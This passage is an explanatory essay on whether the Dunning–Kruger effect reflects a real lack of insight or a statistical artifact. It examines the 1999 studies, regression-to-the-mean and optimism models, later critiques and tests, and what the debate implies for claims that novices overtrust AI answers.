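# Whether novice overconfidence in AI outputs is real or a statistical artifact

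## What the Dunning–Kruger effect is, and how it differs from trusting an AI too much

The Dunning–Kruger effect is the finding that people who score low on a task overestimate their own performance the most. The psychologists David Dunning and Justin Kruger reported it in 1999. In discussions of AI, people usually use it as an explanation, arguing that beginners accept wrong answers from chatbots and other AI systems more readily than experts do because people who know little about a subject cannot tell how little they know.

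That explanation has two weak points. First, researchers have disputed for more than twenty years whether the effect reveals anything about how low scorers think, or comes mostly from the statistics of comparing a test score with a guess about it. Second, the effect is about people's beliefs about themselves rather than about a machine, so whether inexperienced users trust AI too much is a separate question that needs its own evidence.

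### The 1999 studies

In *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, Kruger and Dunning (1999) gave Cornell undergraduates tests of humor, logic and grammar to see how well people judge their own skill. The students also rated their ability against their peers' on a percentile scale from 0 (the very bottom) to 99 (the very top), with 50 as exactly average. In every study but the first, they also guessed the percentile rank of their test score and how many questions they had answered correctly.

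Humor has no right answers, unlike the grammar and logic questions, so Kruger and Dunning had professional comedians rate 30 jokes and scored each student by how closely the student's ratings of the same jokes matched theirs. One set of logic questions came from a guide to the law school admission test. The other was ten puzzles in which the solver sees four cards and must pick which ones to turn over to test a rule about them.

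| Test | Students | Actual percentile of the bottom quarter | Percentile at which the bottom quarter placed its ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humor | 65 | 12th | 58th |
| Logic (law school questions) | 45 | 12th | 68th |
| Grammar | 84 | 10th | 67th |
| Logic (card puzzles) | 140 | 13th | 55th |

The last two columns average about the 12th and 62nd percentiles, the figures in Kruger and Dunning's abstract. Students also misjudged their raw scores. On the card puzzles, those in the bottom quarter solved an average of 0.3 problems out of ten and believed they had solved 5.5.

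The familiar graph of the effect divides the sample into quarters by test score and plots two lines, from the lowest scorers to the highest. The line for actual percentile necessarily climbs steeply, because the researchers sorted people by score. The line for self-rated percentile is much flatter and stays above 50. The bottom quarter therefore rated themselves about 50 points too high, while the top quarter rated themselves too low. Top-quarter students on the logic and grammar tests scored between the 86th and 90th percentiles but put their ability between the 72nd and 76th. Kruger and Dunning attributed this smaller error to people's tendency to assume that a test they find easy is easy for everyone else.

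The four bottom quarters together held 81 students, all at one university, which is weak support for a general claim about people. But later researchers have found the pattern much more widely. *The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents* (Dunning, 2022) cites a study of more than 1,100 medical students, in which those who earned a D+ or lower on their final exam had expected a B− on average.

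Low scorers in the 1999 study were too confident for their scores but generally less confident than high scorers, contrary to the popular retelling that the least competent people are the most confident. On the law school questions, the bottom quarter put its ability at the 68th percentile and the top quarter at the 74th. The figures were 67th and 72nd on grammar, and 55th and 76th on the card puzzles. The one exception was a near tie in how many law school questions they thought they had answered correctly, with the bottom quarter guessing 14.2 and the top quarter 14.0. In *Skill and self-knowledge*, McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022) asked 151 students and graduates to rate their confidence after each of 90 reasoning puzzles, and the poor performers were again less confident than the good ones.

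Kruger and Dunning used "incompetent" to mean less competent than one's peers in a particular domain, not less intelligent. Dunning said in an interview, Nautilus' *Why We Think We Know More Than We Do* (2026), that the effect is "not about being stupid". He added that experts are better than novices at telling their right decisions from their wrong ones, but that experts who are wrong are even more confident than novices who are wrong, a finding that fits the popular version of the effect poorly.

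### Kinds of overconfidence

A person can be overconfident in one sense and not in another. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, distinguished three senses. *Overestimation* is thinking one did better than one did, as when a student believes five of ten quiz answers were right but only three were. *Overplacement* is ranking oneself too high against other people. The better-than-average effect is overplacement across a group, whose members tend to rate themselves above the average of their peers. *Overprecision* is being too sure that a belief is accurate. When people give ranges they are 90% certain contain some quantity, such as the length of the Nile, the ranges contain the right answer less than half the time.

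People often overestimate their own score while underplacing themselves relative to others, or do the reverse. Suppose a student expects to get about five out of ten on a quiz, but it is so hard that everyone gets two. The student has a rough sense of having done badly and guesses three. They know even less about how their classmates did, so they guess closer to their original expectation, say four. The student has overestimated their own score but placed themselves below their classmates. On an easy quiz, they would underestimate their score and place themselves above their classmates. The two measures also differed in the 1999 data. As a group, the students who took the law school questions put their ability at the 66th percentile, which is clear overplacement, but guessed their scores almost exactly, at 13.3 correct answers against a true average of 12.9.

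Many experiments measure confidence by asking people how likely each of their answers is to be right. Moore and Healy object that this method mixes overestimation with overprecision, because being too sure of a single answer is both at once. The method can still be used to check *calibration*, the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. Someone who reports being 80% sure of each of 20 answers is well calibrated if 16 are right, and overconfident by 20 percentage points if only 12 (60%) are right.

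The person with 16 right answers still can't use their confidence to find their mistakes, because they gave the same 80% to the four wrong answers as to the sixteen right ones. They lack *metacognitive sensitivity*, which is how well a person's confidence separates their correct answers from their wrong ones. (Metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking.) The reverse is also possible. *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging* (Pournaghdali, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a person who reports 100% confidence on every correct answer and 60% on every wrong one. These ratings separate the right answers from the wrong ones perfectly, but they are badly calibrated, because about 60% of the answers rated at 60% should be right and none are.

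Sensitivity also depends on skill at the task. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, imagine someone who performs a two-choice task at chance. Half of the answers are right by luck, and introspection can't reveal which ones. Low scorers will therefore tend to show low sensitivity however well they can assess themselves, so researchers who want to measure self-assessment ability have to adjust for performance.

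### Three claims about the unskilled

Arguments about the effect tend to confuse three claims. The simplest is that low scorers overestimate themselves on average. This is the Dunning–Kruger effect itself, which describes what researchers see when they compare scores with self-estimates but doesn't explain it. Dunning has answered critics who call the effect unreal by arguing that the misjudgments exist whatever causes them, and that a medical student who expects a B− and gets a D+ may carry that error into practice.

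One explanation, the noise-plus-bias account, is that self-estimates are equally noisy and equally optimistic at every skill level. People know only roughly how well they did, so their guesses cluster around a common, flattering default. If everyone guesses near the 60th percentile, a person at the 12th is far off and a person at the 70th is nearly right, although neither is better at judging their own performance. Regression to the mean strengthens the pattern, because people who are extreme on one measure tend to be less extreme on a second, imperfectly correlated one.

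Kruger and Dunning proposed the dual-burden account, which holds that lacking a skill also keeps people from noticing that they lack it. Their example was grammar. Writing a correct sentence and spotting an incorrect one require the same knowledge, so a person without it makes mistakes and then fails to see them. They did not expect this to apply to every skill, since a bad golfer can see the ball land in the wrong place. As evidence, they offered an experiment in which a short lesson in logic made low scorers' self-estimates more accurate.

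The dual-burden account combines two claims, that unskilled people have worse insight and that this makes them overestimate themselves. McIntosh and colleagues rightly separate these claims, because someone might be poor at telling their right answers from their wrong ones and still be suitably modest about their total score.

Both accounts predict the famous graph, so it can't be used to decide between them. Unskilled people differ from skilled people in self-insight only under the dual-burden account. People nearly always rely on that account, knowingly or not, when they cite the effect to explain why beginners believe chatbots.

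### From judging oneself to judging an AI

Someone who asks a chatbot a question must judge both how likely their own answer is to be right and how likely the chatbot's is. These two kinds of confidence can change independently. If anything, ordinary overconfidence works against overtrust, because a low scorer who overrates their own answer has less reason to replace it with the chatbot's. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 papers on how people use AI advice, lists users' belief in their own ability to make decisions as one reason they hold back from AI.

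People often ask chatbots questions they know they cannot answer themselves. Kruger and Dunning did not expect their effect to appear in such cases, because people need some minimum of knowledge before they can believe they are right. Most people, for example, readily admit that they cannot translate Slovenian proverbs. A user in that position may rate their own ability very low and the AI's very high.

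The dual-burden account does offer one link between misjudging one's own work and misjudging an AI's. Kruger and Dunning argued that judging how well a task was done, whoever did it, takes the same skills as doing it. To test this, they called back 17 students from the bottom quarter of the grammar study and 19 from the top quarter, and had each of them grade five other students' tests. The grades correlated with the true scores at 0.66 on average for the top group and 0.37 for the bottom group. If this also applies to chatbots, people with little skill in a subject should be worse at telling a chatbot's good answers from its bad ones.

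That is plausible, but it is a prediction about sensitivity, and a poor judge can be too harsh as well as too generous. Kruger and Dunning added up the size of the grading errors and ignored their direction, so the larger total for the weaker students (17.4 points against 9.2) does not show that those students overrated what they read.

### Trust and reliance

Believing an AI is also different from acting on its advice. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as an attitude, roughly the expectation that a machine or person will help one reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain. They describe trust as resting on beliefs about the machine and shaping the user's intentions, which in turn lead to behavior. *Reliance* is that behavior, which for AI advice means following it, adjusting towards it or rejecting it. When the issue is whether an AI's answer is correct, the relevant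 part of trust is the user's belief.

Factors other than trust can affect whether people rely on a machine. An operator may trust a machine but lack the time to engage it. A user may doubt a machine but follow it to save time or effort, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out. The students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted human experts more than AI systems but relied more on the AI systems, partly because of the social barriers to asking a person.

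*Overtrust* is believing that an AI output is more likely to be correct than the user's evidence warrants. *Over-reliance*, as experimenters measure it, is following AI advice that is wrong. It can occur without overtrust. Someone who knows that a system errs one time in ten, but follows it every time, will follow the wrong answers too. Lee and See use "overtrust" somewhat differently, to mean trust that exceeds what the system can do. Their standard is easier to apply, but it doesn't account for what the user could have known. This is a serious drawback when judging beginners, because a beginner who has only seen a system succeed may have reasonable grounds for trusting it more than its abilities justify.

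### Who counts as a novice

The word "novice" covers at least three kinds of people, including the *domain novice*, who has little skill in the subject of the task, and the *AI novice*, who has little experience or knowledge of AI. A tax lawyer with thirty years' experience who opens a chatbot for the first time is a domain expert but an AI novice. A teenager who uses one every day and asks it about tax is a domain novice but not an AI novice. There is no reason to expect them to make the same mistakes. The lawyer can check the answer but may not know that chatbots sometimes invent their sources. The teenager may know this but be unable to tell which sources are invented.

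A *low scorer* is someone near the bottom of a particular sample. Every sample has a bottom quarter, however skilled its members are. Researchers have reported the Dunning–Kruger effect among medical residents and tournament chess players, and even the weakest tournament player in a study is not a beginner at chess. Kruger and Dunning were loose about this distinction. They explain in a footnote that they mean people less competent than their peers, but in their introduction they treat "the relatively incompetent" and "novices" as the same group.

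The experiments on AI advice have a different gap, which is that they rarely include experts. Raees and Papangelis classed the participants as novices in 20 of their 22 papers. They put the other two in a category for domain or AI users, which combines two kinds of experience. Experiments like these can show that novices follow wrong advice, but with so few experts for comparison, they can seldom show that novices follow it more than experts do.

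### What the claim about novices would require

"Novices overtrust AI more than experts" usually refers to domain novices. A person overtrusts an AI answer when the probability they assign to its being correct is higher than their evidence warrants. The claim is true if, on the same AI answers and among people with equal experience of AI, the assigned probability minus the warranted one averages above zero for domain novices and higher for them than for domain experts. The same test applies to AI novices, but the people compared must be equally skilled in the subject and differ in their experience of AI. Neither version requires people to overrate themselves, so proving or refuting the Dunning–Kruger effect would not settle either one.

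Novices can be more confident than experts in an AI's wrong answers without trusting the AI too much. Suppose an AI gets eight of ten legal questions right, and everyone knows its record. Novices, who cannot check the answers, give each one an 80% chance of being correct. Experts, who can check them, give 95% to each of the eight right answers and 20% to each of the two wrong ones. The novices are 60 points more confident than the experts in the wrong answers, and will probably follow more of them. Yet confidence averages 80% in both groups, which matches the AI's record, and the novices have believed no more than their evidence supports. The experts' advantage is sensitivity, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Novices would overtrust the AI if their confidence in those ten answers averaged more than 80%, say 90%. They would overtrust it more than the experts do if their confidence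 exceeded what their evidence warrants by a wider margin than the experts' did.

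## How noise and general optimism produce the Dunning–Kruger graph

The noise-plus-bias account can reproduce the Dunning–Kruger graph from two numbers. One measures how closely people's guesses about their scores follow their actual scores, and the other measures how much people overrate themselves in general. Each number is the same for low and high scorers.

### Deriving the graph

Let *x* be a person's test score, measured in standard deviations above or below the average score. (The standard deviation is a measure of spread. In a bell-shaped distribution, about two thirds of people are within one standard deviation of the average.) Let *y* be the score the person thinks they got, in the same units. Let *r* be the correlation between *x* and *y*, which is 0 if they have no straight-line relationship and 1 if they have a perfect upward straight-line relationship. Let *b* be the group's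 general optimism, the amount by which the average self-estimate exceeds the average score.

If self-estimates are as spread out as scores, and rise with them in a straight line, people with score *x* will on average guess:

expected self-estimate = *rx* + *b*

If *r* = 0.3 and there is no optimism, people who score one standard deviation below average will guess, on average, that they are only 0.3 standard deviations below it, so they overestimate themselves by 0.7. People who score one standard deviation above average underestimate themselves by the same amount. The Dunning–Kruger graph shows averages for each quarter of the sample. In a bell-shaped distribution, the quarters have average scores of −1.27, −0.32, +0.32 and +1.27. Multiplying each score by 0.3, adding *b* and subtracting the original score gives the average errors below.

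| Quarter of the sample | Average score | Average error if *b* = 0 | Average error if *b* = +0.5 | Average error if *b* = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | −1.27 | +0.89 | +1.39 | +0.39 |
| Second | −0.32 | +0.23 | +0.73 | −0.27 |
| Third | +0.32 | −0.23 | +0.27 | −0.73 |
| Top | +1.27 | −0.89 | −0.39 | −1.39 |

The errors in the *b* = 0 column come from regression to the mean alone. *The persistent irony of the Dunning-Kruger Effect* (McIntosh and Della Sala, 2022) illustrates this with height and weight. Among 100 people, the 25 shortest will not all be among the 25 lightest, so as a group they rank higher for weight than for height. The imperfect correlation between height and weight fully explains this, so there is no need to look for a reason why short people are overweight.

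McIntosh and Della Sala argue that regression can explain why bottom scorers misjudge themselves by more than top scorers do, because self-estimates regress towards the average self-estimate. In the 1999 humor study, that average was near the 65th percentile, not the 50th. Estimates that drift towards a high average stay fairly close to the truth for top scorers but end up far above it for bottom scorers. Some people rule out regression because it produces symmetrical errors on its own, but in the table, adding optimism of half a standard deviation produces the lopsided pattern.

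These numbers are also realistic. An optimism of 0.5 puts the average guess at about the 64th percentile. If the people in this example reported percentiles, the bottom quarter would on average place itself at about the 53rd and the top quarter at about the 74th. The corresponding averages for Kruger and Dunning's students on the card puzzles were 55 and 76. The lines for grammar and the law school questions were flatter, so matching them would require a weaker correlation or more tightly bunched guesses.

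### The better-than-average effect

Optimism of this size is common. *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect* (Magnus and Peresetsky, 2022) cites a survey in which 42% of engineers ranked their own work in the top 5%, and another in which 94% of college professors considered themselves above average. Most people can be above average on some measures, because a few very low values can pull the average down. But on a percentile scale the average is the 50th percentile, so a group that places itself at the 65th on average must be overestimating itself.

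The law school questions from 1999 show what this optimism adds, because the students were optimistic about their rank but not about their score. The mathematician Gaze (2023) points out in *Debunking the Dunning–Kruger effect* that the bottom quarter answered about 10 of the 20 questions correctly and the top quarter about 17. Both groups guessed about 14, which was four too high for the bottom quarter and three too low for the top. These errors are nearly symmetrical, as we would expect without general optimism. When the same students guessed how their scores ranked, the bottom quarter said the 62nd percentile, about 50 points too high, and the top quarter said the 68th, about 18 points too low.

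Gaze objects that percentiles grossly exaggerate the overestimation. They do enlarge it, because a gap of seven questions between the top and bottom quarters becomes more than 70 percentile points. But a student competing for a place at law school needs to know their rank, and the students in the bottom quarter badly misjudged theirs.

Two assumptions also reproduce the pattern in a much larger dataset. In *Study Report*, Greenberg and Cobeta (2024) gave 1,817 Americans a set of intelligence tasks and asked them how many of 100 random people of their age and gender they would beat on an IQ test. On average, the bottom quarter put themselves at the 63rd percentile and the top quarter at the 70th. Greenberg and Cobeta then simulated people who place themselves between their true level and the average. The simulated line had the right slope but was too low. When they added six IQ points to every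 simulated self-estimate, the line matched the real one almost exactly.

This match is less impressive than it looks, because a straight line has only a slope and a height, and a model with two adjustable numbers, *r* and *b*, can fit any such line. The simulation shows that the graph can arise without a special deficit in the unskilled, but it can't rule one out.

### Why the error falls as the score rises

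The formula above assumed that self-estimates and scores are equally spread out. Without that assumption, the slope of the line that best predicts self-estimates from scores is the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two spreads. The error is the self-estimate minus the score, so its slope is lower by exactly 1:

slope of error on score = *r* × (SD of self-estimates ÷ SD of scores) − 1

When this slope is negative, low scorers overestimate themselves more than high scorers do. It is negative unless self-estimates are spread out enough to make up for their weak correlation with scores. With *r* = 0.3, they would have to be more than three times as spread out as the scores.

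If each person's error (guessed percentile minus actual percentile) is plotted against their actual percentile, the slope of the fitted line is r × (SD of guesses / SD of actual percentiles) − 1, where r is the correlation between guesses and actual percentiles. Percentile ranks are evenly distributed, so their standard deviation is about 29 points. Guesses between 0 and 99 can't have a standard deviation above 50 points, even if half the sample guesses 0 and half guesses 99. The ratio of the two therefore can't exceed about 1.7, and any correlation below about 0.58 guarantees a downward slope. General optimism doesn't affect the slope, because it raises every error equally.

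Several researchers have reproduced the pattern with random numbers, including Phillip Ackerman, Margaret Beier and Kristy Bowen in 2002. Replication Index's blog post *The Dunning-Kruger Effect Explained* quotes their simulation. They generated 500 pairs of random numbers with a correlation of 0.19, which they took from Kruger and Dunning's data, and called one number in each pair knowledge and the other self-reported knowledge. The bottom quarter averaged −1.22 on knowledge and −0.21 on self-report, and the top quarter averaged +1.36 and +0.27. Multiplying the knowledge averages by 0.19 gives −0.23 and +0.26, close to the simulated self-report averages.

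The best-known simulation removes the correlation between test scores and self-assessments entirely. *Random Number Simulations Reveal How Random Noise Affects the Measurements* (Nuhfer, Cogan and colleagues, 2016) uses random numbers to model data from 1,154 people who took a science literacy test and assessed their own competence. Gaze, who worked on the study, describes 1,154 fictional people, each with a random test score and a random self-ranking from 1 to 100. The self-rankings average about 50 in every quarter of the test scores. The fictional people in the bottom quarter outperform only 12.5% of the sample on average, so they overestimate themselves by 37.5 percentile points.

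Gaze concludes that Kruger and Dunning's experiment showed only that most people think they are better than average. The simulation doesn't support this, because its simulated people have no such tendency, yet the bottom quarter still overestimates itself by 37.5 points. Most of the overestimation in the experiment comes from the weak connection between self-estimates and scores. Optimism accounts for the rest and for the lopsidedness.

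A different kind of randomness produced no Dunning–Kruger effect in another of Greenberg and Cobeta's simulations. The 1,000 simulated people had IQ-like skill scores with a standard deviation of 15, and each guessed their true score plus a random error with a standard deviation of 30. In the formula, these errors lower the correlation to about 0.45, but they also make the guesses about 2.24 times as spread out as the scores, so the product of the two is 1. Low scorers' guesses are often far off, but they are too low as often as too high.

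Noise produces the graph only if guesses also bunch around a common value or are limited by the ends of the scale. Real guesses do bunch, since almost nobody in the bottom quarter of a class claims to be the worst student in it.

### Unreliable tests and imperfect self-knowledge

Self-estimates can fail to match scores because the test measures skill poorly or because people judge their own performance poorly. Both cause regression to the mean, and researchers debating the effect have often confused the two.

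Test scores depend partly on luck. A student may happen to have revised the right chapter, or guess well on a few multiple-choice questions. A test's *reliability* is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between people. If people who know their own skill perfectly and report it honestly take a test with a reliability of 0.7, the bottom quarter of scorers will include a disproportionate number of unlucky people. That quarter's average score is 1.27 standard deviations below the mean, but its average skill is only 0.7 × 1.27, or 0.89, standard deviations below. Its members therefore seem to overestimate themselves by 0.38 standard deviations, even though their self-assessments are accurate.

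McIntosh and Della Sala trace this artifact to "double-dipping", or using the same test score both to rank people by ability and to judge whether their self-estimates are too high. Bad luck on the test therefore both lowers a person's rank and makes their self-estimate look inflated. *Unskilled but Aware of It* (Nuhfer and Fleisher, 2026) reports that the Dunning–Kruger pattern also grows with the amount of guessing in a population.

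An unreliable test distorts the comparison when researchers ask people how skilled they are, because luck affects the scores. If researchers instead ask how many questions people got right, luck is part of the correct answer. Replication Index points out that a score of 60% is still the share of questions a student got right, however badly the test measures ability. An unlucky student with that score who guesses 70% is wrong about the score but may still have insight into their own skill.

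People judge their own skill imperfectly, and they would do so even if the test measured it perfectly. In the noise-plus-bias account, these self-judgments are equally imprecise at every skill level, so the imprecision is not a special deficit of the unskilled.

When people have little information about their skill, it can be sensible for them to guess that they are close to average. Greenberg and Cobeta use the example of someone who has never played darts. Before the first throw, their best guess is that they are about as good as other beginners. Three misses are weak evidence that they are worse, so they should lower their estimate slightly. They should conclude that they are really bad only after a hundred terrible throws. Until then, a poor player who reasons well will overestimate their skill.

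The effect can be larger among people who reason perfectly than among people who guess noisily. Suppose everyone gets a hint of how well they did, which correlates with their score at 0.3, and makes the best possible use of it. Because the hint is weak, their guesses stay close to the average, with a standard deviation of only 0.3. The slope of guesses on scores is then 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09, and the bottom quarter overestimates itself by 1.16 standard deviations, compared with 0.89 for the noisier guessers in the table.

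Nobody in that example is biased in the ordinary sense. If we group the same people by their guesses, each group's average score equals its average guess, as we would want from a good forecaster. Gelman (2021), in *Can the “Dunning-Kruger effect” be explained as a misunderstanding of regression*, recommends checking forecasts by plotting outcomes against predictions. Kruger and Dunning's graph instead plots predictions against outcomes, which can make even excellent predictions look too flat.

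Real self-estimates are probably not so sensible. Greenberg and Cobeta argue that adults have plenty of evidence about their own intelligence from school and work, and that a line as flat as the one they found suggests people use too little of it. Reasoning well from weak evidence also can't explain why the average guess is near the 65th percentile.

### The 2002 exchange

Krueger and Mueller (2002) began the statistical criticism of the effect in *Unskilled, unaware, or both?*. (Krueger is a different psychologist from Kruger.) They repeated the experiment and found the usual lopsided errors. They then tested several other variables that might explain the link between low scores and overestimation, as differences in metacognitive skill should have done, but none did.

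Regression and the better-than-average effect, however, were enough to explain the lopsided errors. When Krueger and Mueller statistically removed either one, the lopsidedness disappeared, as the formula leads us to expect. Without optimism, the errors at the top and bottom are equal and opposite, and without regression, everyone overestimates themselves by the same amount. Krueger and Mueller even found that high scorers were worse judges in one respect. When predicting their own rank, they were more likely to ignore their estimates of how well others had done.

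Krueger and Mueller also argued that the test scores were unreliable and that the poorest performers were therefore "not as deficient as they seem". Kruger and Dunning concentrated on this argument in their reply, which appeared in the same issue. They agreed that unreliability could contribute to the pattern but said it couldn't fully explain it. They and their colleagues later corrected for unreliability in further data, and Dunning wrote in a 2011 review that the correction had "only a negligible impact" on how much the bottom performers overestimated themselves.

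According to Replication Index, this reply dealt with the minor criticism but not the major one, and the arithmetic supports that view. Suppose self-estimates have a slope of 0.3 on test scores and the test has a reliability of 0.7. If luck on the test doesn't affect people's self-estimates, correcting for the test's unreliability means dividing 0.3 by 0.7, which gives a slope of 0.43 on actual skill. People with little skill still overestimate themselves unless the slope is close to 1. The correction removes the artifact but leaves the regression that comes from imperfect self-knowledge. The noise-plus-bias account therefore also predicts that the pattern will survive the correction, so its survival is no evidence for the dual-burden account.

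Dunning gave a better answer in the 2011 review, where he wrote that calling the pattern regression relabels it without explaining why people's beliefs about their performance are so loosely connected to the performance itself. It is fair to ask for that explanation, and statistics alone can't provide it. The dual-burden account is one possible explanation. Another is that people get too little feedback, which may be as true of good performers as of bad ones.

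### The ends of the scale

Someone at the 12th percentile can underestimate their rank by at most 12 points but can overestimate it by 87. For someone at the 88th, these limits are reversed. If both guess their rank with some random error, the first will tend to guess too high and the second too low. The econometricians Magnus and Peresetsky believe this is the whole explanation of the Dunning–Kruger effect.

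Magnus and Peresetsky studied 665 economics students in Moscow who took a statistics exam between 2016 and 2019. Halfway through, each student predicted their total grade out of 100, and anyone who came within three points earned a bonus point. The researchers modeled each prediction as the student's true grade plus a random error. If the result fell outside the scale, the model moved it to a random distance inside the nearer end, because no student actually predicts 0 or 100. They report a near-perfect fit and conclude that the effect "does not reflect human nature".

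Magnus and Peresetsky's own estimates cast doubt on this. In the version of their model that fits the average predictions almost perfectly, the random errors have a standard deviation of 29.6 points, but the errors in the students' actual predictions had a standard deviation of only 13 points. When they estimated the size of the errors from the individual predictions, they got a realistic 12.7 points, but the model then fitted the strong students less well than the weak ones. They attribute this to a shortage of data, since only 14% of the grades were above 60. It may equally be that strong students' predictions lean towards the middle for reasons unrelated to the end of the scale.

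The card puzzles in the 1999 study are a clearer case. The bottom quarter solved an average of 0.3 problems out of ten, so they could hardly have guessed too low. But the limits of the scale can't explain the size of their error. If people guessed their true score plus a random error, and any guess outside those limits became a 0 or a 10, the average guess for such low scores would stay below 5 even if the errors were enormous. These students guessed 5.5 on average, so they must also have been drawn towards a common, flattering default.

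Tests also have limits, separate from the limits on people's guesses. A very hard test gives zero to both weak and very weak test-takers, and a very easy one gives full marks to both good and excellent ones. Psychologists call these floor and ceiling effects. In Greenberg and Cobeta's simulations, a test with a high floor and a low ceiling produced a small Dunning–Kruger effect among people who guessed their own skill roughly but without bias. The effect grew when the researchers also made the test noisier. They call such effects "fake" because they come from the limits of the test, not from psychology.

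### Hard tasks

The better-than-average effect depends on the task. People tend to rate themselves above average at things that feel easy, such as driving, and below average at things that feel hard. If general optimism makes the Dunning–Kruger graph lopsided, the imbalance should reverse on a hard enough task, with top performers misjudging themselves more than bottom performers do.

Katherine Burson, Richard Larrick and Joshua Klayman tested this in a 2006 study that gave the noise-plus-bias account its name. As McIntosh and Della Sala describe it, they made quiz questions harder by demanding very precise answers. People then rated themselves pessimistically whatever their score, so the worst performers judged their rank fairly accurately and the best performers greatly underestimated theirs. The last column of the table above shows the same pattern.

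Neither the 1999 graph nor the hard-quiz graph is best read as a measure of insight. The reasoning people usually apply to the 1999 graph would imply that the hard quiz shows skilled people lack insight. But when everyone guesses a low rank, the people who really rank low are right by coincidence. This result counts against the dual-burden account, which gives no reason why unskilled people should become good judges of their rank when the questions get harder. It is strong evidence that general optimism makes the usual graph lopsided.

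The reversal applies to people's ranks and not necessarily to their scores. Moore and Healy found that people tend to overestimate their scores on hard tasks and underestimate them on easy ones. The Moscow students did the same. In 2017, when the exam was unusually hard or the students unusually unmotivated, the average grade was 33.3 and the average prediction was 5.2 points too high. In the other three years, average grades were between 41 and 43, and predictions were about three or four points too low. The average prediction varied by less than two points over the four years, while the average grade varied by almost ten.

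A single experiment can make low scorers look overconfident or realistic, depending on how hard the questions are and whether the researchers ask participants to estimate their scores or their ranks.

### Whether the effect is a mere artifact

Some critics conclude that the Dunning–Kruger effect does not exist. In *The Dunning-Kruger Effect is Autocorrelation*, a widely read post on the blog Economics from the Top Down, Blair Fix argues that the graph correlates a variable with itself. Readers of the graph are led to compare the error in self-assessment, *y* − *x*, with the score, *x*. Since *x* appears on both sides, a relationship will appear even if *x* and *y* are random numbers. Fix demonstrates this with 1,000 imaginary people whose self-assessments are unrelated to their scores, and describes the data as numbers "which could not possibly contain the Dunning-Kruger effect".

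But they do contain it. If self-assessments are unrelated to scores, people with low scores guess the same as everyone else on average, and so overestimate themselves. In a world without the effect, self-estimates would rise point for point with scores, as they did in Greenberg and Cobeta's simulation of unbiased guessers. Fix's imaginary people know nothing about their own ability, which is an extreme case of imperfect self-knowledge and not a neutral starting point. ("Autocorrelation" is also an odd name for the problem, since statisticians normally use it for a series that correlates with its own earlier values.)

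A weather forecaster who predicts 15°C every day will be too warm on cold days and too cool on hot days, so the errors will correlate perfectly with the temperature. The temperature is on both sides of this comparison too, but people who trust the forecast will still be underdressed in January. The pattern can't show that the forecaster is worse at forecasting in winter. Fix's argument does establish the equivalent point, that the Dunning–Kruger graph can't show that low scorers are worse at judging their own performance.

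Gelman makes a similar concession to Kruger and Dunning, writing that even if regression accounts for the entire effect, it is still useful to know that people with low ability overestimate how well they will do. When Dunning accused McIntosh and Della Sala of denying that the effect exists, they likewise replied, in *Overconfident defenders of the Dunning-Kruger effect* (2022), that the effect is strong, but that statistical artifacts shape it so much that it provides no real evidence for the dual-burden account.

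That is the right conclusion, although they use "artifact" too broadly. The word fits overestimation that comes from bad luck on the test or from a test that can't separate bad performers from worse ones. Better tests would remove that overestimation, and the people involved may have made no mistake. But overestimation that comes from imperfect self-knowledge and general optimism would remain however much the test improved, so it shouldn't be called an artifact.

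The graph of four averages can't show whether low scorers are more uncertain. If everyone's insight is equally poor and the limits of the scale don't distort the results, self-estimates should rise in a straight line with scores and scatter equally widely at every level. If low scorers have worse insight, their guesses should scatter more widely, or the line should flatten at the bottom. Averaging within quarters hides the scatter and most of any bend, so Gignac and Zajenkowski tested for both in data on individuals. Jansen and colleagues compared models with and without a deficit in insight among low scorers.

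## Tests that separate a real lack of insight from the artifact

### Scatter and curvature

In 2020, Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski used the Glejser test to look for uneven scatter in self-estimates. They fitted a straight line predicting self-estimates from test scores, then correlated the scores with each person's distance from the line, whether above or below. A negative correlation means that low scorers' self-estimates are harder to predict. They also checked for a bend by adding the square of the score to the regression. If the resulting curve is nearly flat among low scorers and steeper among high scorers, self-estimates follow ability more closely as ability rises.

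Gignac and Zajenkowski applied both checks to people's ratings of their own intelligence. The line relating these ratings to measured intelligence was essentially straight, and the scatter around it did not differ significantly across levels of measured intelligence. The same data still produced the Dunning–Kruger graph when averaged within quarters.

This result depends partly on how researchers convert self-ratings to IQ points. Participants marked one of 25 columns, in five groups labeled from "very low" to "very high", and Gignac and Zajenkowski spaced these ratings evenly along the IQ scale. Hiller (2023), in *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski*, objected that a bell-shaped scale would probably have been more appropriate and that the even spacing had likely produced the equal scatter. Moving from the 50th to the 60th percentile takes about 4 IQ points, while moving from the 90th to the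 99th takes about 16, so a bell-shaped scale stretches the ends and widens the scatter among people who rate themselves very high or very low. Gignac and Zajenkowski reanalyzed their data with Hiller's conversion and reported in *Still no Dunning-Kruger effect* that they again found no evidence for the hypothesis.

In *Less-Intelligent and Unaware?*, Hofer, Mraulak and colleagues (2022) then looked at separate kinds of intelligence. They asked 281 people, mostly university students, to estimate their own IQ on a slider from 55 to 145. Afterwards, the participants took verbal, numerical and spatial tests, and the researchers averaged the scores to measure general intelligence.

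| Ability | Correlation between score and distance from the line | 95% confidence interval | Upward bend in the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | −.06 | −.22 to .06 | No |
| Verbal | −.17 | −.29 to −.05 | Some sign, but not robust |
| Numerical | .04 | −.16 to .16 | Only with one unusual participant included |
| Spatial | .03 | −.08 to .15 | No |

Only verbal intelligence showed the scatter that the dual-burden account predicts. The correlation is small but not trivial. If the distances follow a bell curve, it implies that verbal self-estimates were about 10 IQ points from the line in the bottom quarter and about 7.5 in the top quarter. Gignac and Zajenkowski recommend counting a result as support only when both the scatter and the bend are significant, and the verbal result does not meet that standard.

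The other three results don't rule out a deficit. A study of this size has about an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of .17, so it could easily miss one of .10. The participants also had an average general IQ of about 109, so the sample included few of the low scorers the theory is about.

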